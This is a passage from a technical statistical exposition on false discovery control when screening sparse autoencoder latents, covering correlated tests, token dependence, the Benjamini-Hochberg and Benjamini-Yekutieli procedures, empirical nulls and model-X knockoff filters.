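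Crowding also prevents the pre-activations from all being uncorrelated with one another. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the overlap between directions. For $m$ unit-length directions in $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between different directions add up to at least $m(m-d)/d$, counting each pair twice. With 32,768 directions in 512 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.044. If the entries of $h$ were uncorrelated and had equal variance, these cosines would be the correlations between pre-activations.

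A correlation of 0.044 is negligible for one pair, but the effect of such correlations adds up over more than 500 million pairs. If a researcher tests all the pre-activations at the 0.05 level and none is related to the label, the expected number of false flags is 1,638, as in the earlier screen. The standard deviation of the count would be about 39 if the tests were independent. With the smallest correlations that the bound allows, it is about 236, so a single screen can land much further from the average.

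The nonlinearity partly breaks these links. In the smallest case, $h$ is a single number with a standard normal distribution and the two pre-activations are $h$ and $-h$, so their correlation is $-1$. Setting negative values to zero gives two latents with a correlation of about $-0.47$. Neither latent is a function of the other, because when one is zero, the other could be any positive number. But they are still strongly dependent, because whenever one is positive, the other is zero.

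The same happens on a larger scale. The SAEs in Luo and colleagues' study have 20 active latents out of 16,384 on an average token. Each active latent gives an equation for $h$, and each inactive one gives only an inequality, because its pre-activation fell below the cut-off. Twenty equations can't determine a vector of several hundred numbers, but the 16,364 inequalities narrow it down considerably. Low dimension therefore casts doubt on the assumption that a variable still varies once the others are known. If it doesn't vary, a test of the conditional null has no power.

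### Mostly zeros, with a long tail

With 20 of 16,384 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 819. Part of the reason is that ordinary text has a long tail of rare tokens, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) plot in *Position*. Some latents fire much more often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and the latent that ranked highest in Enkhbayar's analysis was active on 74% of inputs.

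If a latent fires on one token in 819, always with the same strength, its activation is almost 29 standard deviations above its mean each time it fires. A normally distributed variable would never reach that value in any realistic sample, and it would almost never equal exactly zero, as this latent does on all other tokens.

Rare firing limits what a test can find. In a sample of 4,096 independent tokens, half of them labelled positive, this latent fires about five times. Even if all five tokens are positive, the two-sided p-value is about

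$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625,$$

so the latent can't reach 0.05 however good a detector it is. Passing Bonferroni's correction for 32,768 latents takes at least 21 firings, all on the same side, which would need a sample of about 17,000 tokens. A test that relies on a normal approximation may report a smaller p-value for the five firings, but that number would be wrong.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, note that a few tokens, including the first of every text, have activation vectors ten to a hundred times longer than any others. In some layers of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the SAE's reconstruction error. Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded such tokens when they measured reconstruction quality. If a researcher leaves them in, an average or a correlation may depend on a handful of tokens.

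The shape of the data may make the normal approximations behind many p-values inaccurate. It may also violate the assumption of a joint normal distribution, which Enkhbayar used to generate knockoffs.

### Tokens from the same text

Besides the latents, the samples also depend on one another, because a language model computes each token's activations using the tokens before it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) projected a token's activation vector onto the space spanned by the preceding 500 vectors, which captured up to 80% of its variance. Any 500 directions would capture some of the variance by chance, so this figure overstates the dependence, but nearby activations were also clearly correlated.

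Individual latents also tend to stay active from one token to the next. Among the 1,000 most active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the average run of consecutive active tokens grew from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. Even with an average run of 1.8 tokens, a latent that fires on 5% of tokens has a 44% chance of firing again on the next token, a correlation of about 0.41 between neighbouring tokens.

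Leaving gaps between sampled tokens doesn't make their activations independent. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, the activation vectors remained correlated at every distance, because all vectors from the same text share a component. This component was larger in deeper layers.

To see what this does to a test, suppose a researcher has $N = 1{,}000$ sentences of $n = 25$ tokens, each sentence labelled positive or negative as a whole. The researcher treats the 25,000 tokens as independent samples and compares a latent's average activation in the two groups. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the latent's activations on two tokens of the same sentence, and $\sigma_Z^2$ the variance of its activation. The variance of an average over all the tokens is

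$$\frac{\sigma_Z^2}{Nn}\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for independent tokens. With $\rho = 0.2$ it is $1 + 24 \times 0.2 = 5.8$, and the variance of the difference between the groups grows by the same factor. The 25,000 tokens therefore estimate that difference about as precisely as 4,300 independent tokens would.

The true standard error is $\sqrt{5.8} \approx 2.41$ times the one the researcher calculates. A test at the 5% level flags a latent when the difference exceeds 1.96 calculated standard errors, which is only $1.96/2.41 \approx 0.81$ true standard errors. An unrelated latent exceeds this threshold about 42% of the time. The table applies this calculation to a screen of 32,768 unrelated latents, all with $\rho = 0.2$.

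| Cut-off for p | Intended error rate per test | Actual error rate per test | Intended false flags | Actual false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 42% | 1,638 | about 13,600 |
| 0.0000015 (Bonferroni) | 0.00015% | 4.6% | 0.05 | about 1,500 |

Bonferroni's correction fails here because the p-values that go into it are not valid.

The value 0.2 is only an illustration. If a latent has the run length of 1.8 and firing rate of 5% described above, and its correlation decays geometrically with distance, the average correlation within a 25-token sentence is about 0.055. The variance is then 2.3 times what the test assumes, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 20% of the time. Any component shared by the whole text would raise that rate further. Labels that vary from token to token, such as whether a token is a verb, raise it less because the errors within a sentence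 partly cancel.

Dependence between tokens can make the p-values themselves wrong, because they assume independent samples. Researchers can address this by treating each text, rather than each token, as one sample. In the example, the researcher averages the latent's activation over each sentence and runs the test on the resulting 1,000 averages. Because the sentences have equal lengths, the difference between the groups is the same as before, but the standard error now reflects the variation between sentences and the test is wrong about 5% of the time. Ma and colleagues also used one value per text, recording each latent's highest activation. Using one value per text also leaves fewer zeros, because a latent that fires on one token in 819 can be active in up to 3% of 25-token sentences.

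If a sample contains several sentences from one document, the document is a safer unit than the sentence, because activations depend on one another across sentences. Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with ones they had assembled from unrelated sentences. After a latent fired, the activations stayed aligned with its direction for longer in the natural documents.

Activations from separate documents can also become dependent if the researcher runs the documents through the model as one long input. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined four unrelated texts in this way. Most of the plotted latents switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later texts. Running each text separately prevents this carry-over.

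## The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and correlated tests

Treating each text as one sample can give every latent a valid p-value, but the p-values of different latents still depend on one another. The form of that dependence determines whether the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the FDR below the chosen level.

### The step-up rule

Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq p_{(m)}$, and choose a level $\alpha$. BH gives the $k$th smallest p-value a limit of $\alpha k/m$ and finds the highest rank that meets its limit:

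$$R = \max\{k : p_{(k)} \leq \alpha k/m\}.$$

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags the $R$ latents with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value meets its limit. Here is the rule applied to ten p-values with $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Meets its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
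| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.850 | 0.10 | no | no |

The p-value of the latent at rank 3 is above its limit, but BH still flags that latent because the p-value at rank 5 is within its limit. Bonferroni's correction at the same level would apply a limit of 0.01 to every latent and flag only two.

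The limits come from estimating the share of false flags. With a cut-off of $t$, at most $mt$ unrelated latents pass on average. If $k$ latents pass in total, that share is at most about $mt/k$, which equals $\alpha$ when $t = \alpha k/m$.

In the earlier screen of 32,768 latents, 200 of which were related to sentiment, BH at $\alpha = 0.1$ would set a cut-off near 0.00009 and flag about 26 related latents and 3 unrelated ones. This cut-off is almost the same as the 0.0001 that looked like a sensible compromise, but the researcher can find it without knowing how many latents are related.

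### Why the bound holds for independent tests

The proof considers one unrelated latent $j$ at a time. Let $R^{(j)}$ be the number of flags BH would make if $p_j$ were replaced by 0. Sun (2026) proves in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not* that BH flags latent $j$ exactly when $p_j \leq \alpha R^{(j)}/m$, and that $R = R^{(j)}$ in that case. In the table, replacing 0.034 by 0 still gives five flags, and 0.034 is below the limit of 0.05 for rank 5, so BH flags that latent. Replacing 0.090 by 0 gives six flags, but 0.090 is above the limit of 0.06 for rank 6, so BH does not flag that one.

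Each false flag adds $1/R$ to the FDP. If the tests are independent, $R^{(j)}$ carries no information about $p_j$, because it depends only on the other p-values. And since latent $j$ is unrelated to the label, $p_j$ falls below any value $t$ with probability $t$. The expected contribution of latent $j$, given $R^{(j)}$, is therefore

$$\frac{P\big(p_j \leq \alpha R^{(j)}/m\big)}{R^{(j)}} = \frac{\alpha R^{(j)}/m}{R^{(j)}} = \frac{\alpha}{m}.$$

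Adding up the contributions of all $m_0$ unrelated latents gives an FDR of $\alpha m_0/m$, which is never more than $\alpha$.

### Positive regression dependence

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that BH also controls the FDR under positive regression dependence, a weaker condition than independence. This condition means that learning that an unrelated latent has a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the other p-values are large.

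To put this in symbols, call a set $D$ of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any entry of a list in $D$ always gives another list in $D$. The condition is that for every unrelated latent $j$ and every increasing set $D$,

$$P\big((p_1, \dots, p_m) \in D \mid p_j = t\big) \text{ does not decrease as } t \text{ grows.}$$

This is enough because a small $p_j$ then tends to come with many other flags, which dilute a false one. Write $t_k = \alpha k/m$. The contribution of latent $j$ to the FDR is

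$$\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{1}{k}\,P(p_j \leq t_k,\ R = k) = \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m P(R = k \mid p_j \leq t_k).$$

Larger p-values can only reduce the number of flags, so "at most $k-1$ flags" is an increasing event, and its probability given $p_j \leq t$ does not decrease with $t$. Hence

$$P(R = k \mid p_j \leq t_k) \leq P(R \leq k \mid p_j \leq t_k) - P(R \leq k-1 \mid p_j \leq t_{k-1}).$$

When we add these differences over $k$, all terms cancel except the last, which is 1. The contribution is again at most $\alpha/m$.

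One-sided tests can satisfy the condition. Suppose a researcher tests only whether latents are more active on positive sentences, and the test statistics are jointly Gaussian. Lei (2026) explains in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* that positive regression dependence then holds if no unrelated latent's statistic is negatively correlated with any other. When the statistics are differences between group averages, the correlation between two of them equals the correlation between their latents within each group, provided that correlation is the same in both groups. So near copies, such as the two French latents A and B, don't stop the procedure from controlling the FDR. The theorem also doesn't require continuous test statistics (see the lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*), which helps with latents that are almost always zero.

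Competing latents, such as the general and specific latents in the toy model of absorption, violate the condition. A single such pair is enough to violate it if at least one of the two latents is unrelated to the label.

If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the FDR may still be close to the chosen level. *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (Lyu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with eight one-sided Gaussian tests in which the FDR is 21/20 of the level, or 0.105 at a level of 0.1. It also shows that for such tests, if every null hypothesis is true and no correlation is positive, the FDR at a small level $q$ is at most about $q + q^2/2$, however many tests there are. Lei found worse cases, in which unrelated variables are positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with the related ones. In these cases, the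 FDR at a level of 0.1 can get arbitrarily close to 0.152.

### Two-sided tests

Most screens are two-sided because the researcher doesn't know in advance whether a latent will be more or less active on positive sentences. This can break positive regression dependence even if all correlations are positive. Suppose latent A is more active on positive sentences, and latent B is positively correlated with A but unrelated to whether a sentence is positive. B gets a small two-sided p-value when its test statistic is far above or far below zero. When B's statistic is far above zero, A's tends to be higher too, which makes A's p-value smaller. When B's statistic is far below zero, A's tends to be lower, which makes A's p-value larger.

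For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for two-sided Gaussian tests with any correlations, and extensive simulations supported this. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, July 2026) disproved it with a counterexample that the language model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. In the counterexample, one random factor affects all the test statistics. The statistics for the true nulls, which make up 96% of the tests, move with the factor, while those for the real effects move against it. At a level of 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of tests is large enough.

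Sun traced the excess to the 6% of analyses in which the factor is above 1.5. In those analyses, the factor moves the nulls away from zero and the real effects towards it, so BH flags more nulls and fewer real effects. In the other 94%, BH is stricter than it needs to be.

Lei then showed that BH can exceed its level at every level between 0 and 1. An upper bound followed on November 29, 2026, when Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved that for two-sided tests with jointly Gaussian nulls,

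$$\text{FDR} \leq u\,\big(1 + \log(1/u)\big), \qquad u = e\,q\,\frac{m_0}{m},$$

whenever $u < 1$. The table compares this bound, calculated for $m_0/m = 1$, with the values that Lei's constructions can approach.

| Level $q$ | Lei's constructions, one-sided | Lei's constructions, two-sided | Wei's upper bound, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.407 |
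| 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.626 |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.875 |

The worst-case false discovery rate for two-sided tests at a level of 0.1 therefore lies between 0.121 and 0.626. Lei conjectures that the constructions are essentially the worst case for very small levels, and Wei proved this when a fixed number of common factors accounts for all the dependence. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026) gives another bound for correlations that decay with the distance between tests in some ordering. This assumption suits neighbouring genetic variants better than latents, whose positions in a dictionary are arbitrary.

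Typical violations are probably much smaller than the worst case. In Wei's example, 199 nulls have correlations of 0.09 with one another and $-0.3$ with the one real effect. The FDR of two-sided tests is 0.994 times the level at 0.05 and 1.003 times the level at 0.005. Sun cautions that most of the reassuring simulations assign the real effects to variables at random. This rules out the alignment between effects and correlations that Dobriban's counterexample relies on. Such alignment is plausible in an SAE because latents for related concepts tend to be correlated and to respond to the label together. Even so, an FDR of 0.12 instead of 0.10 would be a minor problem for most screens.

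### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction and its price

A researcher who wants a guarantee under any dependence can run BH at a stricter level. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that it suffices to replace $\alpha$ by

$$\frac{\alpha}{H_m}, \qquad H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}.$$

For 32,768 tests, $H_m$ is about 11, so a level of 0.1 becomes about 0.009. In the sentiment screen, the researcher then finds about 4 related latents instead of about 26.

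Bonferroni's correction, which also holds under any dependence, would find about 6 latents at a level of 0.1. It also bounds the FWER, so here it finds more than the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction (BY) and gives a stronger guarantee. BY has a looser cut-off than Bonferroni's only when it flags more than $H_m$ latents, or at least 11 in this dictionary. For the ten p-values in the first table, BY flags one latent and Bonferroni's correction flags two. BY is worth using when it flags many latents. With 1,000 flagged, its cut-off is about 91 times Bonferroni's.

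Wei's bound is an alternative to BY for two-sided Gaussian tests. It guarantees an FDR of at most 0.1 if the researcher runs BH at about 0.0075, whatever the number of tests. BY is less strict up to about 330,000 tests. For the 2.1 million latents in the search for the toxic persona latent, BY would require running BH at about 0.0066, so Wei's bound would be slightly less strict. Another option is e-BH, which uses e-values instead of p-values and doesn't need the factor $H_m$.

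BY is so strict because it has to cover even very unusual forms of dependence. Wei describes a construction in which the p-values of the real effects depend on the smallest null p-value, so that just enough real effects pass for that null to pass too. Nothing in a network obviously produces this kind of dependence. When someone will retest a screen's results, ordinary BH seems more reasonable, even though there is no proof that it controls the false discovery rate for correlated two-sided tests.

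### Why one list can be much worse than the FDR

Even when the guarantee holds, correlation can make the FDP vary widely from one analysis to the next. In a hypothetical example, 168 of the 32,768 latents are so strongly related to the label that BH always flags them. The other 32,600 are unrelated to it and form 100 independent groups of 326 exact copies. This arrangement satisfies positive regression dependence, so BH at level 0.1 has an FDR below 0.1.

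All the latents in a group share one p-value, so BH flags either the whole group or none of it. In about 86% of analyses, it flags no group and the list has no false flags. In the other 14%, it flags at least one group, and at least 66% of the flags are false. The FDP averages just under 10% across analyses, even though it isn't close to 10% in any of them.

Weaker correlations also have a large effect. Sun starts from an exact formula for the FDP of a BH analysis with at least one flag. If $\tau = \alpha R/m$ is the cut-off that BH arrives at, then

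$$\text{FDP} = \alpha\,\frac{m_0}{m} \times \frac{\text{share of unrelated latents with } p \leq \tau}{\tau}.$$

The fraction on the right is 1 on average for a cut-off fixed in advance, but it can be much larger in one sample because correlated errors don't average out across latents. If the test statistics of the unrelated latents spread more widely than a standard normal distribution, the share of them that passes will be far larger than $\tau$. Sun simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them null, at a level of 0.1, so the FDR should be about 0.09.

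| Root-mean-square correlation | Mean FDP | Standard deviation of the FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| 0.07 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.052 |
| 0.14 | 0.089 | 0.073 |

The mean false discovery proportion barely changes because the errors are partly self-correcting. When the test statistics spread more widely, more null tests pass, but so do more real effects. BH then sets a looser cut-off, at which the excess of false flags is proportionally smaller.

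When an SAE computes 32,768 latents from 512 activations, the latents' values before the nonlinearity have a root-mean-square correlation of at least about 0.044. According to Sun's approximation, the false discovery proportion then has a standard deviation of roughly 20% to 30% of its mean. If the activations varied in only 100 dimensions, the correlation would be at least 0.1 and the standard deviation about 60% of the mean. The approximation assumes that BH flags a substantial share of all the tests, so it is only a rough guide for a screen with just a few dozen flags.

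Sun also created 1,000 data sets with the real correlations between genes in liver samples, which had a root-mean-square value of about 0.28. BH at a level of 0.1 had a mean FDP of 0.080, comfortably below its target. But in the fifth of the data sets with the highest FDP, an average of 27% of the flags were false, against 1.5% in the fifth with the lowest. In a well-known set of leukaemia data, BH flagged 1,579 of 7,128 genes at the same level, and Sun estimates that 54% of those flags are false. (The estimation method tends to err on the high side.)

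Someone who reports a single list of latents may therefore want a different guarantee, such as a bound on the probability of $k$ or more false flags.

### Estimating the null distribution from the data

The statistician Bradley Efron proposed a remedy for samples in which the null statistics spread too widely or too narrowly. It starts from a model with two groups, which Lin and Tokdar (2026), in *Covariate-localized False Discovery Rates*, extend. If $z$ is a test statistic, its density over all the tests is

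$$f(z) = \pi_0 f_0(z) + (1 - \pi_0) f_1(z),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the share of true nulls, $f_0$ is the density of their statistics and $f_1$ is that of the real effects. The probability that a test with statistic $z$ is a true null is then $\pi_0 f_0(z)/f(z)$, the local false discovery rate. Textbook tests take $f_0$ to be the standard normal density. Efron's empirical null instead estimates the mean and standard deviation of $f_0$ from the bulk of the statistics, on the assumption that nearly all of the bulk is null.

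Lin and Tokdar use an empirical null to test whether the neurons in each of 7,004 pairs of biological neurons fire in synchrony. Pairs that share a neuron have dependent statistics. The estimated null distribution has a mean of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.74, instead of 0 and 1. A statistic of $-1.5$ has a two-sided p-value of 0.13 under the standard normal distribution, but it is 2.7 standard deviations below the estimated mean, so its p-value under the empirical null is 0.007. For a statistic of 2.5, the p-value falls from 0.012 to 0.007. An empirical null can therefore produce more flags as well as fewer.

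The assumption about the bulk is a problem for SAEs. Almost every latent that ever fires probably responds at least slightly to any label, and many small real effects also widen the bulk. Lin and Tokdar note that real effects close to zero can distort it even if the true null distribution is standard normal. A wide bulk might reflect correlated errors or thousands of weak but real relations, and we can't tell which from the statistics alone. In the second case, using the empirical null changes the question from whether a latent is related to the label to whether it is more strongly related than most latents. That may well be the better question, but setting a minimum effect would make it explicit.

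One estimated curve also has to apply to all the latents, even though a latent that fires five times in the sample has a very different null distribution from one that fires on 74% of inputs. Lin and Tokdar prove an error guarantee for their own procedure, but it holds only in the limit of many tests and requires real effects to stay a minimum distance from zero.

### P-values that assume too much

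BH and its relatives assume that each p-value is valid, meaning that an unrelated latent's p-value falls below $t$ with probability at most $t$. The earlier screen violated this assumption by treating tokens from the same sentence as independent samples, and BH at a level of 0.1 would flag about 12,800 of the 32,768 unrelated latents. BY would not solve the problem, because it makes the same assumption.

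*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a search for "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to a single concept. The search covered 2,304 neurons, 192 in each of 12 layers, in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables. The data were records from a hospital emergency department, and the concepts were diagnostic codes.

They calculated the mutual information between each neuron's activation and each concept, which measures how much the activation reveals about the concept. They then ranked the neurons for each concept by mutual information. If a share $\hat{p}$ of neurons has at least as much mutual information with the concept as neuron $i$, then neuron $i$ has a surprisal of $-\log \hat{p}$. The neuron's selectivity $s$ for the concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all $C$ concepts. A selectivity of 1 would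 mean that the neuron stands out for one concept and ranks last for every other.

To get p-values, Knauer and Rodner assumed that the mutual information scores are independent across neurons and the surprisals independent across concepts. The surprisals then follow an exponential distribution, and the p-value for selectivity is

$$(1 - s)^{C-1}.$$

The p-value for surprisal is $\hat{p}$. They took the smaller of the two p-values and applied Bonferroni's correction for two tests on each of the $N \times C$ pairs, where $N$ is the number of neurons. For each of four prediction tasks, they reported the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity, and two of the four pairs were significant. The stronger result was for a neuron in the last layer, which had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations and a corrected p-value of 0.0000021.

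This number depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. Because $\hat{p}$ can't be smaller than $1/N$, multiplying it by $2NC$ always gives at least $2C$, so surprisal can never be significant after the correction. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

Suppose there are 20 concepts. Under independence, the uncorrected probability that an unrelated neuron reaches a selectivity of 0.73 for a given concept is $0.27^{19}$, or about 0.000000000016. Now suppose that the neuron's surprisals for the other 19 concepts are all equal, because these concepts overlap so much that a neuron informative about one is informative about all. The neuron then needs only one unusually low surprisal, not 19. The probability rises to about

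$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.73 \times 19} \approx 0.019,$$

and about 44 of the 2,304 neurons should reach that selectivity by chance. Real concepts lie between these extremes, but patients often have several related diagnoses, and a neuron that carries much information about a patient's health could rank highly for many codes. Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumption among the limitations of their study and mention dependence between layers and between codes.

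A better approach than assuming independence would be to pair each patient's activations with another patient's codes and see how often the whole search finds an equally selective neuron. Shuffling whole records this way preserves the dependence among neurons and among codes, and breaks only the link between neurons and codes.

### When the correction makes no difference

*The Tangled Web They Weave* uses small networks that sort points in the plane into four quadrants. For a group of neurons, the method gradually changes the input until those neurons switch off, then tests whether the activation of another neuron has changed by more than a minimum amount. Significant links form a directed simplicial complex, a graph extended with triangles and their higher-dimensional analogues (simplices) to represent links that involve more than two neurons. The paper accepted the same structures with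 Bonferroni's correction as with BH and BY.

Many of these tests share the same changed inputs, so their p-values depend on one another in an unknown way, and BH is not guaranteed to control the false discovery rate. However, for two networks with hand-designed weights, tested with 512 inputs, each of the eight complexes (one per network and quadrant) had the same simplices with and without a correction. The p-values of accepted and rejected links were several orders of magnitude apart, and all the cut-offs fell between them.

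The minimum effect mattered far more. With a small positive minimum, the complexes contained 6 to 16 simplices, not counting single neurons. With a minimum of zero, they contained 28 to 90, and some were still growing as the number of inputs increased.

The study then built complexes of up to 365 simplices for trained networks. Networks with random weights gave complexes of comparable size, even though they classified points no better than chance, so size alone doesn't show that training creates rich structure. In one of the two architectures, five of the twelve complexes for untrained networks were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

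A stricter correction would not have prevented the mistaken conclusion, because the links in the random networks are probably not false discoveries. When a neuron in a random network is switched off, other neurons do change. The FDP could therefore be zero in both the trained and the untrained networks. The null hypothesis for each link is that the target neuron's activation changes by no more than the minimum, and rejecting it gives no information about whether training produced the link. Only the comparison with untrained networks showed that the size of a complex is not evidence of learning.

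## Knockoff filters

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs valid p-values, which are hard to get for the conditional null. This null holds when a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. The standard approach is to fit a logistic regression of the label on all the variables and test each coefficient. In simulations with 500 samples and 200 correlated variables, Candès and colleagues found that this test gave a null variable a p-value below 0.05 in up to 19% of data sets. The p-value was below 0.001 in up to 2.3% of data sets, more than 20 times the rate expected of a valid test. More samples didn't help if the number of variables grew in proportion.

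Knockoff filters don't use p-values. The version that applies to SAE latents, model-X knockoffs, allows any relation between the latents and the label, but it requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the latents. Nobody knows this distribution for a real SAE, so the researcher has to approximate it.

### From synthetic copies to flags

For each text, the researcher generates a vector of knockoffs $\tilde{Z} = (\tilde{Z}_1, \dots, \tilde{Z}_m)$ from the latents $Z$. The knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

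$$(Z, \tilde{Z})_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (Z, \tilde{Z}) \ \text{ for every set } S, \qquad \tilde{Z} \perp Y \mid Z.$$

The first condition, swap exchangeability, is that swapping any set $S$ of latents with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all $2m$ variables unchanged. The second is that the knockoffs are independent of the label given the latents. This holds automatically if the researcher generates the knockoffs without looking at the label.

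Shuffling a latent's values among the texts preserves its distribution but does not achieve swap exchangeability, so the shuffled copy is not a valid knockoff. In the French example, latent C fires on accented letters. It satisfies the conditional null but is correlated with latent A, which fires on exactly the French texts. A shuffled copy of C would be uncorrelated with A and therefore with the label, so C would look relevant by comparison. A valid knockoff of C is as strongly correlated with A as C is.

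The researcher then computes an importance score $T_j$ for each latent and $\tilde{T}_j$ for its knockoff, for example the absolute values of their coefficients in one penalised regression on all $2m$ variables. The test statistic is the difference

$$W_j = T_j - \tilde{T}_j.$$

Random forests or neural networks can also supply the scores. The method only has to treat latents and knockoffs alike, so that swapping latent $j$ with its knockoff flips the sign of $W_j$ and leaves every other $W$ unchanged.

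Suppose latent $j$ satisfies the conditional null and we swap its column of data with its knockoff's. By the first condition, the joint distribution of latents and knockoffs stays the same. Their relation to the label also stays the same, because neither column adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. The swapped data are therefore as probable as the original data, but $W_j$ has changed sign, so a null latent is as likely to have $W_j = 0.3$ as $W_j = -0.3$. The same argument applies to swapping any set of null latents at once, so given the absolute values, the signs of the null $W$s are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

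This gives a way to count false flags without knowing which they are. About as many null latents lie above a threshold $t$ as below $-t$, and relevant latents rarely have a strongly negative $W$. Let $a(t)$ be the number of latents with $W_j \geq t$ and $b(t)$ the number with $W_j \leq -t$. The rule known as knockoff+ takes as its threshold $\tau$ the smallest positive $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + b(t)}{a(t)} \leq q,$$

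and flags every latent with $W_j \geq \tau$, or none if no threshold qualifies.

To see why this bounds the false discovery rate (FDR), let $R$ be the number of flags, and let $V^+$ and $V^-$ be the numbers of null latents with $W_j \geq \tau$ and $W_j \leq -\tau$. The threshold guarantees that $1 + V^- \leq qR$, so the false discovery proportion (FDP) satisfies

$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V^+}{R} \leq q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}.$$

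If the threshold were fixed and $N$ null latents lay beyond it in either direction, $V^+$ would be distributed like the number of heads in $N$ fair coin flips. The expected value of $V^+/(1+V^-)$ would be $1 - 2^{-N}$, which is below 1. A martingale argument extends this bound to a threshold that depends on the data, so the FDR is at most $q$.

Because of the added 1, the numerator is never less than 1, so knockoff+ flags either at least $1/q$ latents or none.

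| Latents with $W_j \geq t$ | Latents allowed with $W_j \leq -t$, $q = 0.1$ | Latents allowed with $W_j \leq -t$, $q = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | threshold never qualifies | threshold never qualifies |
| 10 | 0 | threshold never qualifies |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 |
| 129 | 11 | 5 |

At $q = 0.05$, knockoff+ returns either nothing or at least 20 entries. The search for the toxic persona latent ended with ten latents, so knockoff+ could not have returned that list at this level.

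If only eight latents are relevant and $q = 0.1$, any nonempty list has at least two false entries and an FDP of at least 20%. The filter can keep the FDR at or below 10% only by returning an empty list at least half the time. BH and e-BH have no such minimum list size. Candès and colleagues also describe a version without the added 1, but it bounds only a modified FDR, which adds $1/q$ to the number of flags in the denominator.

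### Gaussian knockoffs and near copies

If the latents have a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the researcher only has to match covariances. Exchanging latent $k$ with its knockoff must not change its covariance with latent $j$, so $\tilde{Z}_k$ needs the same covariance with $Z_j$ as $Z_k$ has. Only the covariance between a latent and its own knockoff is free. Let $s_j$ be the amount by which it falls short of the latent's variance, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these amounts. The joint covariance matrix is then

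$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - D \\ \Sigma - D & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

The regression formulas for normal variables give the mean of $\tilde{Z}$ given $Z$ as $(\Sigma - D)\Sigma^{-1}Z$ and its covariance as $\Sigma - (\Sigma - D)\Sigma^{-1}(\Sigma - D)$. Multiplying these out gives the recipe for generating knockoffs:

$$\tilde{Z} \mid Z \sim N\big(Z - D\Sigma^{-1}Z,\ \ 2D - D\Sigma^{-1}D\big).$$

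A large $s_j$ is desirable, because it makes a latent easy to distinguish from its knockoff. But the joint matrix is a possible covariance matrix only if $2\Sigma - D$ has no negative eigenvalues, which means that for any weights $v_k$,

$$\sum_k s_k v_k^2 \leq 2\,\text{Var}\Big(\sum_k v_k Z_k\Big).$$

Scale every latent to variance 1, and let $R_j^2$ be the share of latent $j$'s variance that the other latents predict linearly. Now set $v_j = 1$ and choose the other weights so that the sum on the right is the error of that prediction. The inequality becomes $s_j \leq 2(1 - R_j^2)$, so the correlation between latent $j$ and its knockoff is at least

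$$1 - s_j \geq 2R_j^2 - 1.$$

If the other latents predict 90% of a latent's variance, its correlation with its knockoff is at least 0.8. If they predict 99%, the correlation is at least 0.98, and it is very hard to tell from a regression which of the two columns better predicts the label. $W_j$ then tends to be small even for a relevant latent.

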